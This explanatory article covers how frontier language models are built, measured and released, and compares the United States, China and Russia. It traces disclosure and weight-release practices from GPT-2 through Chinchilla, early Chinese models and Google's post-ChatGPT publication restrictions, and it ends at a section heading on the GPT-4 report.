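# Frontier language models in the United States, China and Russia: who builds them and how openly they are released

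## Frontier models, forms of release and measures of leadership

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a piece of text will continue. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek all run on such models, as do the Russian assistants Alice and GigaChat. Frontier models are the most capable ones at a given date, and the set changes every few months. A few firms build them, nearly all in the United States and China. Russia's main developers, the internet company Yandex and the bank Sber, are well behind the frontier. Some firms sell access to a model but keep the model itself, while others let anyone download it. Which country is ahead, and how open its models are, depends partly on definitions and counting rules, several of which are less neutral than they look.

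### What a language model consists of

A model handles text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. Developers fix the list of possible tokens before training. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), an early study of how models improve with size, the list had 50,257 entries. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token on the list. Software then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

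Parameters are the numbers a model uses to turn the text into those probabilities, through a long series of multiplications and additions. They start as random values. During training, an automatic procedure works through a very large body of text and slightly adjusts each parameter to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Further training on examples of good answers then turns the text predictor into a model that follows instructions.

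The parameters of a trained model are usually called its weights, and they are stored as files of numbers. Anyone who has those files and a fairly short program can run the model without the training text or the thousands of chips used to train it, although the largest models are too big for a home computer. This is why much of the argument over openness is about who gets the weights.

OpenAI reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) that GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. GPT-3 uses all of its parameters to process every token. Many later models instead use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a small routing component sends each token through only a few of many interchangeable blocks, called "experts". *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) describes this design as widely adopted.

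The total number of parameters in a mixture-of-experts model determines how much memory it needs, while the number active for each token determines how much arithmetic it does. A hypothetical model with 1 trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, would need nearly six times as much memory as GPT-3 at the same precision but do less than a third of the arithmetic per token. Headlines tend to give the total, which makes these models sound more expensive to train than they were.

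### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that went into training a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A short formula gives a good approximation:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens, where a token that the model sees twice counts twice. The six comes from simple counting. As a token passes through the model, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The procedure then works backwards from the error to find out how each parameter should change, and this costs about twice as much again, so four more. For GPT-3 the sum is:

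6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

Brown and colleagues calculated 3.14 × 10^23 because they used the unrounded figure of 174.6 billion parameters. The formula leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates tokens to one another. They estimated that attention usually accounts for less than 10% of the total in the models they examined. Leaving it out matters more when a model trains on long documents, so *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives the rule only for shorter texts.

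Developers often publish neither N nor D. In those cases Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a large public database of models, tries to estimate training compute from the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips by the training time, each chip's peak speed and the share of that peak the chips achieved, typically 30 to 50%. Meta published enough about its Llama 2 model for Epoch AI to use both methods, which gave similar results of 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP from the hardware and 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP from the formula.

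Estimates of training compute are much less reliable when developers are secretive. Epoch AI may have to infer compute from a model's test scores or from second-hand reports about the training run. It gives each estimate a 90% interval, which extends by a factor of 3 in either direction for "confident" estimates, 10 for "likely" ones and 31 for "speculative" ones. The estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is in the speculative group. A claim that one undisclosed model used twice the compute of another is therefore close to guesswork.

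### Forms of release

Developers can release a model in roughly seven ways, which the table orders from most to least closed.

| Form of release | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|
| Kept inside the firm | Nothing, beyond reading whatever the firm publishes |
| Limited access | Selected organisations can use the model on the developer's terms |
| App | Anyone with an account can type requests into a website or phone app |
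| API | Programmers can connect their own software to the model on the developer's servers, usually for a fee |
| Open weights, restrictive licence | Anyone can download, run and modify the model, but the licence limits some uses, often commercial ones |
| Open weights, permissive licence | Anyone can do the same for almost any purpose, including selling the result |
| Weights with code and data | Anyone can also study how the developer made the model and try to rebuild it |

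The largest step in openness is from offering a model through an API to releasing its weights for download. A developer that keeps the weights private can watch for misuse, repair faults, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. Nobody can recall weights once they are public, and users can train the safeguards out of them. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that users of open weights can keep their data private, adapt the model to a task and rely on it not changing, but that openness also rules out many of the measures closed developers use to detect and stop misuse.

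The table is a variant of an older scheme. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorted systems announced between 2018 and 2022 into six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted (called an app above), API, downloadable and fully open. A staged release widens over time, so a model's level can depend on the date. For example, OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019.

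Solaiman also treats gating, or admitting only approved users, as a separate choice that a developer can combine with an app, an API or a download. This is simpler than giving limited access its own row. But gating a download is a weak control, because approved users can pass the files on. Even a staged release can fail in this way. The weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developer first offered hosted access.

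Developers often call any downloadable model "open source". The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a stricter definition for AI in 2024. It requires that everyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system, for any purpose and without asking permission. The developer must release the weights, the full code for training and running the model, and enough information about the data that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". Developers may withhold data they cannot lawfully or practically share, provided they describe it fully. InfoQ (2024), a software news site, noted that the definition does not prescribe a licensing mechanism, especially for data and parameters, where copyright questions remain unsettled.

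The definition is less strict about data than Solaiman's top level, which requires every component to be downloadable, but stricter about licences. Solaiman counts BLOOM, a multilingual model built by a community of more than 1,000 researchers, as fully open, but it fails the definition's "any purpose" test because its licence rules out certain uses. Most models that newspapers call open source fall further short of the definition because they come without training code or a full account of the data, so the accurate term for them is "open-weight".

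### Disclosure

What a developer publishes about a model is separate from who can use it. The OECD lists code, documentation and data as layers of an AI system, and counts the weights as data. A developer can release some of these layers without the others.

In the early 2020s, Google's laboratories often published long papers on models whose weights they withheld, including Gopher and PaLM. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) could therefore list Gopher's 280 billion parameters, 325 billion training tokens and 5.46 × 10^23 FLOP, which readers can check with the formula above. It put PaLM at 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about eight times the figure for GPT-3.

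The reverse combination, public weights with a private training recipe, is now common. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by the Stanford University institute HAI, classifies 95 notable models from 2025 by form of release. API access was the most common form, with 45 models, followed by open weights without restrictions. Only four of the 95 came with open-source training code, and 80 came with none. Most of the freely downloadable models must therefore have been released without open-source training code.

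### Measures of leadership

The simplest way to compare countries is to count their notable models. For 2025, Stanford HAI counted 50 from the United States, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea and 1 from the United Kingdom. It used Epoch AI's list, which includes a model if it has more than 5,000 citations, has more than a million monthly users, cost more than a million dollars to train (or 1% of the record training cost, if that is higher), achieved the best result on a recognised test, is historically important, or is judged notable by Epoch AI's staff.

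A count like this gives a minor success the same weight as a model that changes the field. It also favours firms that release often, and less prominent models can take months to enter the database. It may also have undercounted China. Epoch AI dropped the notability requirement when it studied the growth of Chinese training compute in early 2025, because Chinese models had been less likely to meet it.

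Ratings from blind votes come closer to measuring everyday usefulness. On sites such as Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site uses many thousands of these votes to rate each model, much as chess federations rate players from their games. The ratings reflect visitors' preferences among answers to their own requests, so a wrong answer can win if it is confidently worded and well formatted. Few visitors bring a task that would take an expert a day to judge.

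Composite indices combine many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. The Epoch AI version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, draws on 41 of them. It borrows a method from school examinations, where pupils who sat different papers still need comparable marks. Epoch AI assumes that a model with capability C will score, on a benchmark of difficulty D,

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

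where α sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. A computer fits all three quantities at once to the published results. The scale itself is arbitrary: Epoch AI fixed Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. On two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4, a model at 150 should score 59% on the one with a gentle slope and 72% on the one with a steep slope. A gap in raw percentages therefore means little until one knows which test produced it.

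The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses a simpler weighted average for its index. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 has nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. The tests are mainly in English, so a developer that has focused on Chinese or Russian gets little credit for that work.

A single total score also hides how much a model's results vary between kinds of task. Epoch AI compared how 15 benchmarks rank models and found an average correlation of 0.73, so a model's rank on one test is a decent but imperfect guide to its rank on another. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka cites Mistral Large 4, a French model that scores 26.0 in total, but 40.6 for knowledge work and 13.0 for science.

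Scores from different versions of an index are not comparable either. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the models that grade the answers, and scores rose slightly even though the tested models had not changed. A ranking also depends on which forms of release it includes. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first with 60 points, ahead of the best available model with 56, although nobody could use Claude Fable 5 at the time.

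Release lag is the time between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. A lag in months is easier to grasp than a gap in index points, but it varies by skill. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported AISI's estimate of four to seven months, which covers only cyber capabilities. The lag is usually measured from the closed model's release, so it understates the gap if the developer had already been using the model internally. Leads at the very top are also short, so a statement about who leads needs a date. GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year from March 2023, but the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted little more than three months, according to Epoch AI.

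Compute measures what a country or firm puts into AI. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) defines frontier models as those in the top ten by training compute at release, though another page of the same documentation gives the top five. For whole countries, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Chip smuggling makes the Chinese figure less certain. Epoch AI's estimates of smuggled chips through 2025 range from the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 processors.

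A large stock of chips does not guarantee good models, because firms also use chips to serve customers and their methods differ in efficiency. Parameter counts are also an unreliable guide to quality. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out in August that Qwen 3.8, a 27-billion-parameter model from the Chinese firm Alibaba, scored one point below rivals with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters.

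Downloads measure adoption only for models that people can download, so a closed model with hundreds of millions of users has none. The main source of download counts is Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts model weights. Automated systems may download the same files repeatedly, while a single download can serve an entire company or be copied without being counted again. Small models tend to be downloaded more because they run on ordinary hardware. High counts are good evidence that developers are building on a firm's models, but only weak evidence that those models are the best.

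### Assigning a model to a country

Any national comparison needs a rule for assigning models to countries, and the main sources use different rules. Stanford HAI credits a country if at least one author of the paper introducing the model works at an institution based there, so one model can count for two or three countries. Epoch AI records the country of the developing organisation and labels organisations with ties to several countries "Multinational". Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019*, which covers models above 10^23 FLOP, assigns them by the location of the researchers' institutions and also allows double counting. It nevertheless keeps "Multinational" as a separate entry alongside the United States, Russia and the United Kingdom.

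Google DeepMind, the maker of Gemini, is the hardest developer to assign to one country. DeepMind began in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and in 2023 merged it with Google Brain, a research group based in California. The combined laboratory has its headquarters in London, but many of its researchers work in California. Its parent company, Alphabet, is Californian, and Google runs data centres in many countries. Gemini could count as both British and American under the authorship rule. However, Stanford HAI's tally for 2025 lists 12 models from Google, including DeepMind's, and only one from the United Kingdom, so it can have credited Britain with at most one of the 12.

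For questions about release, it is most useful to assign a model to the country where its parent company has its headquarters. Gemini is American under this rule. Alphabet has the final say on whether Gemini's weights leave its servers, and Alphabet is subject to American export law. In a survey of where AI researchers work, there would be good reason to count much of Gemini as British.

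## 2018 to autumn 2022: published papers, withheld weights and the first national models

Companies were withholding the weights of their best language models well before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which many accounts treat as the moment when AI research stopped being open. OpenAI held back its best language model for most of 2019, and by the spring of 2022 nobody outside Google could run the strongest models described in print. But until about the time of ChatGPT's release, firms that kept their weights still published long papers on how they had built their models, and competitors could learn a great deal from these papers.

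### The habit of publishing

The transformer, the design behind almost all of today's language models, came out of Google. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, presented it as a system for machine translation. Earlier systems read a sentence one word after another, which made it hard to spread the work over many processors. A transformer handles all the words at once. For each token it computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of the other tokens to find out how relevant each of them is, then blends their values in proportion:

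Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are tables of all the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. Softmax turns the comparison scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Nearly all of this is matrix multiplication, which graphics chips do quickly.

Vaswani and colleagues gave the number and width of the layers, the training settings and a link to their code, and they used standard translation datasets. Their larger model took three and a half days to train on one machine with eight chips, so a university group could repeat the whole experiment. They estimated that training it took 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP. Three years later, GPT-3 took about 14,000 times as much, far more than such a group could manage. When a training run costs millions of dollars, few readers can reproduce it from code and a good description, so it matters much more whether the developer releases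 the weights.

Google released the weights of BERT in the autumn of 2018. BERT fills gaps in a text instead of continuing it. During training, software hides some of the words and the model predicts them from the words on both sides. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) reported record results on eleven language tasks. Three weeks later, *Open Sourcing BERT* (Devlin and Chang, 2018) announced that Google was giving away the trained models and the code, including the code for training from scratch. Users could adapt BERT to answering questions in a few hours on a single graphics processor, or in about 30 minutes on one of Google's cloud chips. Google rents out those chips, so the release also helped advertise them.

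### GPT-2: nine months of staged release

OpenAI broke with this habit on 14 February 2019. Its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), described GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to and rated well. OpenAI published a paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full weights, the dataset and the training code because it feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce abuse and spam. It also repeated the prediction in its 2018 charter that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future".

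OpenAI knew that other researchers could rebuild the model, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss what to publish. The Gradient, an online magazine about machine learning, ran essays on both sides. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* called the decision the end of the firm's "love affair with open source". *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended it, arguing that AI research could only make lasting progress if developers considered how people might misuse their models.

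In its February announcement, OpenAI gave no timetable but promised to discuss the strategy again in six months. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI revised its position in May and adopted what it called a staged release. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) later described the whole sequence as a staged release that began in February.

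| Date in 2019 | Parameters of the released version | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes and part of the training text |
| August | 774 million | First report on social impacts and a model-sharing contract |
| November | 1.5 billion | Updated report and a detector for GPT-2's output |

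OpenAI's first posts gave slightly lower figures for the three smaller versions (117, 345 and 762 million).

Between stages, OpenAI shared the larger versions with four research institutions. They could not use the model commercially or pass it on, and had to report to OpenAI every four weeks and send it any manuscript 30 days before submitting to a publisher. Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of ten. The two largest versions scored 6.72 and 6.91, and OpenAI took this small difference as a reason to release the last one. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies found that it could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies.

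By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This is limited support for openness, because the firm was mainly watching public forums, and Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that sophisticated criminals and governments would be much harder to observe. The delay had also become less effective. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and two researchers at Brown University had published a similar model, partly to prove that it was feasible. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish another copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Withholding the weights while publishing the design had delayed public copies by months, with the cooperation of some people who could have released one sooner.

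### GPT-3: a detailed paper and a paid service

OpenAI described its next model, GPT-3, in detail. In May 2020 Brown and colleagues published the layers, widths, batch sizes and learning rates of eight versions, the smallest with 125 million parameters. They also reported that the training text was roughly 60% filtered web pages from the Common Crawl archive, 22% pages linked from Reddit, 16% books and 3% Wikipedia. They disclosed that a bug had left some test questions in the training data and that they could not afford to retrain the model. The main gap was in the description of the two book collections, Books1 and Books2, for which the paper gives little more than names and sizes.

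GPT-3 could also learn a task from a few examples in the user's request, with no further training. This made closed access far more practical, because users could do useful work with the model over the internet without having its weights. BERT's users had needed the weights to retrain the model for each task.

In June 2020 OpenAI launched an API for invited customers and released no weights. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: selling access would help pay for its research, few organisations could run models that large anyway, and an API let the firm cut off harmful users. OpenAI reviewed each application built on the API before it could go live, and within about three months it had received tens of thousands of requests for access.

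On 22 September 2020 Microsoft (2020) announced that it would "exclusively license" GPT-3 for its own products. Microsoft had already built the supercomputer on which OpenAI trained the model. OpenAI (2020) left the word "exclusive" out of its own announcement and stressed that API customers would notice no change. The exclusive license evidently covered the underlying technology, which everyone else could use only by sending requests to it.

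More than two years before ChatGPT, OpenAI gave money as one of its reasons for keeping weights private, and listed it first. The safety argument is harder to judge. OpenAI had just released GPT-2 in full and found little harm, yet it was more restrictive with GPT-3. But GPT-3 was much more capable, so a cautious developer with no commercial interest might have done the same. When OpenAI (2024) explained this history to a US government agency, it repeated the arguments about funding and misuse but left out the one about model size. By then many organisations were running large models of their own.

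### Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM

Google's laboratories gave outsiders even less access to their models than OpenAI did, but published just as much about them. In December 2021, DeepMind presented Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper describing it, runs to more than a hundred pages and covers the dataset, the hardware, low-precision arithmetic and ways of reducing training compute.

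DeepMind's next paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, was more useful to competitors. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) studied how a developer should divide a fixed compute budget between a larger model and more training text. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, so doubling the parameters on a fixed budget means halving the tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* had recommended that a developer with ten times the compute build a model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers had largely followed this advice and trained most of the biggest models on about 300 billion tokens, regardless of size.

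Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best division in three ways. They first took, for each amount of compute, whichever run had reached the lowest loss, the measure of prediction error that training tries to reduce. They then fixed nine budgets, tried different model sizes within each, and looked for the size at which the loss was lowest. Finally they fitted a formula to all the results:

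L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, because nobody can foresee every word of a text. The second term is the penalty for too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for too little text. For Gopher, which was trained on about 300 billion tokens, these penalties are 0.05 and 0.25, so it had too little text for its number of parameters. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens takes a similar amount of compute, but the penalties are 0.08 and 0.16, and the predicted loss falls from 1.99 to 1.94.

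All three methods implied that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual rule of thumb as 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 and Gopher were trained on one or two. The methods differed more on exact sizes, with estimates of the best model for Gopher's compute budget ranging from 40 to 70 billion parameters.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the earlier advice partly to how the 2020 study handled the learning rate, which sets how much each training step adjusts the model. Developers normally lower this rate towards the end of a run. The 2020 study used the same schedule for every run and measured losses partway through, before the rate had fallen, so short runs looked worse than they would have with schedules matched to their length.

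DeepMind tested the rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3. Professional forecasters had expected the best score in June 2023 to be 63.4%. Chinchilla also took much less computing power to run than Gopher because it was a quarter of the size.

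The model card, a short form that describes a model and its uses, rules out any public release of Chinchilla. But a rival with enough chips hardly needed the weights. It could learn from the paper alone that its own largest model was probably several times too big, how many tokens to collect for a given budget, and how to match the learning-rate schedule to the length of the run. It could also copy Chinchilla's layer count, width, batch size and mix of training text (45% web pages and 30% books, for example). Competitors got the results of hundreds of experiments for free, but DeepMind did not release the training text.

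The rule held up reasonably well outside DeepMind. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023), from the chip company Cerebras, found 20 tokens per parameter to be close to optimal on a different, public dataset. At Chinchilla's scale, though, DeepMind had only two training runs to compare. The rule also minimises only the cost of training, and including the cost of serving customers favours smaller models trained for longer. Developers later trained models on far more tokens than the rule recommends. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) puts the open model OLMo-7B at 17.5 times the recommended number.

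Google presented PaLM in April 2022, too soon to benefit from Chinchilla's findings. It had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. It used more than four times Chinchilla's compute but scored 69.3% on MMLU, less than two points above Chinchilla. Google described the architecture, data mixture and hardware set-up in detail but did not release the weights.

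### Open copies of GPT-3

Several groups used GPT-3's published method to build models that outsiders could download. The first was EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that formed on the chat service Discord in July 2020. Its founders included Leahy, who had decided not to publish his copy of GPT-2. OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training text, so the volunteers assembled and published 825 gigabytes of text called the Pile, the public dataset that Cerebras used. In February 2022 they released GPT-NeoX-20B, which they had trained on chips lent by the cloud company CoreWeave, with its code under a permissive licence. It had 20 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as GPT-3, but no larger model of its type had freely downloadable weights at the time.

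In May 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, a model the same size as GPT-3. Anyone could download the smaller versions, but researchers at universities, public bodies and company laboratories had to apply for the largest, and its licence ruled out commercial use. Meta also published its engineers' logbook, more than 100 pages of notes on a training run that used 992 Nvidia A100 chips for about two months. The notes cover machine failures, at least 35 manual restarts, and sudden rises in the loss, after which the team went back to an earlier copy of the weights and tried a lower learning rate. Research papers usually leave out these details, which may be the most useful part for an engineer planning a similar run.

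BLOOM followed in July. Hugging Face coordinated BigScience, the year-long research workshop that built it. The French state provided the computer, a public machine near Paris called Jean Zay, and the team used 384 of its A100 chips for almost four months. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters and handles 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Anyone could download it without applying, under a licence that forbids certain harmful uses. In Russia, Sber had already released the weights of ruGPT-3, and Yandex those of YaLM 100B.

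OPT-175B and BLOOM followed GPT-3 in both size and ratio of training tokens to parameters. Each was trained on fewer than 400 billion tokens, while Chinchilla's rule would have required about 3.5 trillion. Both projects had made their main design decisions before the Chinchilla paper appeared. By the time the two models were released, OpenAI had replaced the original GPT-3 in its API with versions that followed instructions better. The open models therefore let researchers study a model of GPT-3's kind about two years after the original, but they did not match what OpenAI was selling by then.

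### China's first large models

Chinese institutions began to announce models of GPT-3's size within a year of the GPT-3 paper. Huawei, Peking University and Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state-backed research centre in Shenzhen, announced the first, PanGu-α, in April 2021. They trained its largest version, which had 200 billion parameters, on Huawei's Ascend chips, at a time when nearly all other developers depended on chips from Nvidia or Google. They published a detailed paper and the weights of versions with up to 13 billion parameters, but withheld the weights of the largest.

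In June 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed research institute, announced Wu Dao 2.0. News reports highlighted its 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times GPT-3's total. The parameter count is poor evidence that China had taken the lead, because Wu Dao 2.0 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, and BAAI published no full paper from which outsiders could work out its training compute. BAAI did release the software it had written for training mixture-of-experts models.

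Baidu, the search company, built ERNIE 3.0 Titan with Peng Cheng Laboratory and described it in a paper in December 2021. The model has 260 billion parameters, all active for every token, and Baidu did not release the weights. In August 2022, Tsinghua University and its spin-off company Zhipu AI released GLM-130B, a model for English and Chinese. Researchers could apply for the weights for non-commercial use, and the team published its code and training log, much as Meta had done. They trained GLM-130B on about 400 billion tokens, which works out at 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, almost the same as GPT-3 two years earlier.

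These teams relied heavily on published foreign research. Lizka Vaintrob, in an overview for the education non-profit BlueDot Impact, cites analysts who think that a slowdown abroad would probably slow China too. One of their examples is a survey of large models that BAAI issued months after more than 100 Stanford researchers had written a similar one. A Google researcher found that large parts of BAAI's survey were copied from other people's papers. Plagiarism in a survey proves little about engineering, and training PanGu-α on Chinese chips took skills that could not be copied from an American paper. Still, the transformer and most of the training methods in these models came from papers that American laboratories had chosen to publish.

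### Where the frontier lay in mid-2022

The table lists the main models in order of appearance, with GLM-130B just after midsummer. By the headquarters rule, DeepMind's models count as American.

| Model | Country | Parameters | Disclosure | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | United States | 175 billion | Detailed paper | API |
| PanGu-α | China | 200 billion | Detailed paper | Weights of smaller versions only |
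| Wu Dao 2.0 | China | 1.75 trillion in total | No full paper | No public weights for the full model |
| Gopher | United States (built in London) | 280 billion | Detailed paper | None |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | China | 260 billion | Paper | No public weights |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | International volunteers | 20 billion | Paper, code and data | Open weights, permissive licence |
| Chinchilla | United States (built in London) | 70 billion | Detailed paper with scaling formula | None |
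| PaLM | United States | 540 billion | Detailed paper | None |
| OPT-175B | United States | 175 billion | Paper, code and logbook | Weights on application, non-commercial |
| BLOOM | International, on a French computer | 176 billion | Code, logs and account of the data | Open weights, some uses forbidden |
| GLM-130B | China | 130 billion | Code and training log | Weights on application, non-commercial |

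Google had the most capable models that developers had described publicly. PaLM had the highest MMLU score, and Chinchilla came close with less than a quarter of the compute, but outsiders could use neither. OpenAI had the best model available to paying customers. All four models in the table whose full weights outsiders could obtain date from 2022, so open weights at this scale were newer than closed API access.

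Only the United States and China had several teams able to train models of more than 100 billion parameters, but China produced far fewer results that influenced others' work. Vaintrob quotes Stanford's count of 16 American, 8 British and 3 Chinese significant machine-learning systems for 2022. DeepMind probably accounts for much of the British figure, and counting its models as American would further widen the gap between the United States and China.

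## November 2022 to 2024: American laboratories stop disclosing their methods

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 with a blog post but no research paper. In the post, OpenAI (2022) outlined how it had trained the model but gave no parameter count or figures for the training data. Over the next two years, the leading American firms disclosed less about how they built their models and more about the models' test scores and potential harms.

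ChatGPT contained few technical secrets. OpenAI started from a model in its GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training in early 2022. Human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. Trainers then ranked alternative answers to the same message. OpenAI trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict these rankings, and adjusted ChatGPT until its answers scored well. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. OpenAI had described it earlier in 2022 in a paper on InstructGPT, a model that ChatGPT closely resembled. Competitors could therefore read how to build a similar chatbot, but the demand for one surprised them.

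### The commercial shock

The investment bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 57 million users by the end of December (ITIF, 2023) and reached 100 million monthly users in January. Hu (2023) reported in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* that TikTok had taken about nine months to reach 100 million and Instagram two and a half years. UBS worked from an analytics firm's estimates of web traffic, so its totals are approximate. In early February OpenAI announced a subscription at $20 a month.

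Google had a lot to lose because people might ask a chatbot their questions instead of using a search engine. In December the New York Times reported that the company regarded ChatGPT as a "code red" threat to its search business. According to SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022), Google was greatly expanding its efforts to catch up. Tabahriti reported in *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback* that the company also asked its founders for help, and that they discussed AI strategy with executives.

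Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, later said that the company would probably have launched a chatbot a few months afterwards. It had waited because the product "still had a lot of issues", according to Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who left Google in 2022, thought that Google had been protecting its existing revenue. Neither man was neutral, since Pichai ran Google and Suleyman was launching a rival chatbot when he said this. Both accounts imply that Google was already close to having a chatbot it could release.

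On 23 January 2023 Microsoft (2023) announced a "multiyear, multibillion dollar investment" in OpenAI. It did not disclose the sum, which earlier reports had put at $10 billion, according to AIwire's *Microsoft Solidifies Multi-year, Multi-billion Investment in OpenAI* (2023). Microsoft would build OpenAI's models into its own products and remain OpenAI's only cloud provider, and each firm could sell the resulting technology independently. OpenAI (2023) said that a non-profit still governed it and that the money would pay for independent research. But a detailed paper on its next model would now have given competitors methods that Microsoft was spending billions to develop.

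Two weeks later Microsoft presented a new version of its search engine, Bing, with a built-in chatbot. "A race starts today", its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said at the launch (Michigan Public, 2023). GeekWire reported that Microsoft described the model behind Bing only as a new OpenAI model more powerful than ChatGPT. On 14 March, the day OpenAI announced GPT-4, Microsoft confirmed that the model was a version of it. Some members of the public had therefore used GPT-4 for up to five weeks before either company named it.

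### Google restricts its papers

Google changed its publication policy in the same month as the Bing launch. Jeff Dean, its longtime head of AI, told a quarterly meeting of the research division that Google would share papers only after turning the work into products. His reason was that OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers. The Washington Post described the meeting that May in *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, citing two people who knew what Dean had said. Until then Dean had run the division much like a university, and it had published nearly 500 studies since 2019.

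Many employees welcomed the change. Some posted cheerful emoji during the live stream, and one told the newspaper that OpenAI had been "beating us at our own game". People who worked on language models had noticed stricter checks since December, and a former researcher said that a paper could need several rounds of intense review by senior staff. Some researchers resigned over the restrictions. Others worried that competitors would publish the same discoveries first, or that managers would use the reviews to suppress awkward findings. They had in mind a 2020 paper on the harms of large language models, whose authors included Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's Ethical AI team.

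Brian Kihoon Lee, a researcher whom Google had laid off in January, explained the new policy as a shift from peacetime to wartime. Publishing helps the whole field grow, which benefits a firm that leads it, but in wartime, Lee argued, a firm also has to consider how fast its competitors' share is growing. A Google spokesperson responded to the Washington Post by describing the company's internal reviews of AI products, which date from 2018, but did not address the policy on papers.

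The evidence for the policy's exact terms comes from two anonymous sources, but later reports are consistent with it. In Ars Technica's *DeepMind is holding back release of AI research* (2025), seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists described tougher vetting and more bureaucracy. Three former researchers said the laboratory was most reluctant to publish innovations that competitors could use, or results that made Gemini look worse than other models. Google also waits six months before publishing papers it considers strategic, according to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. The delay gives Google time to use a discovery before other scientists can learn from it.

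### What the GPT-4 report left out

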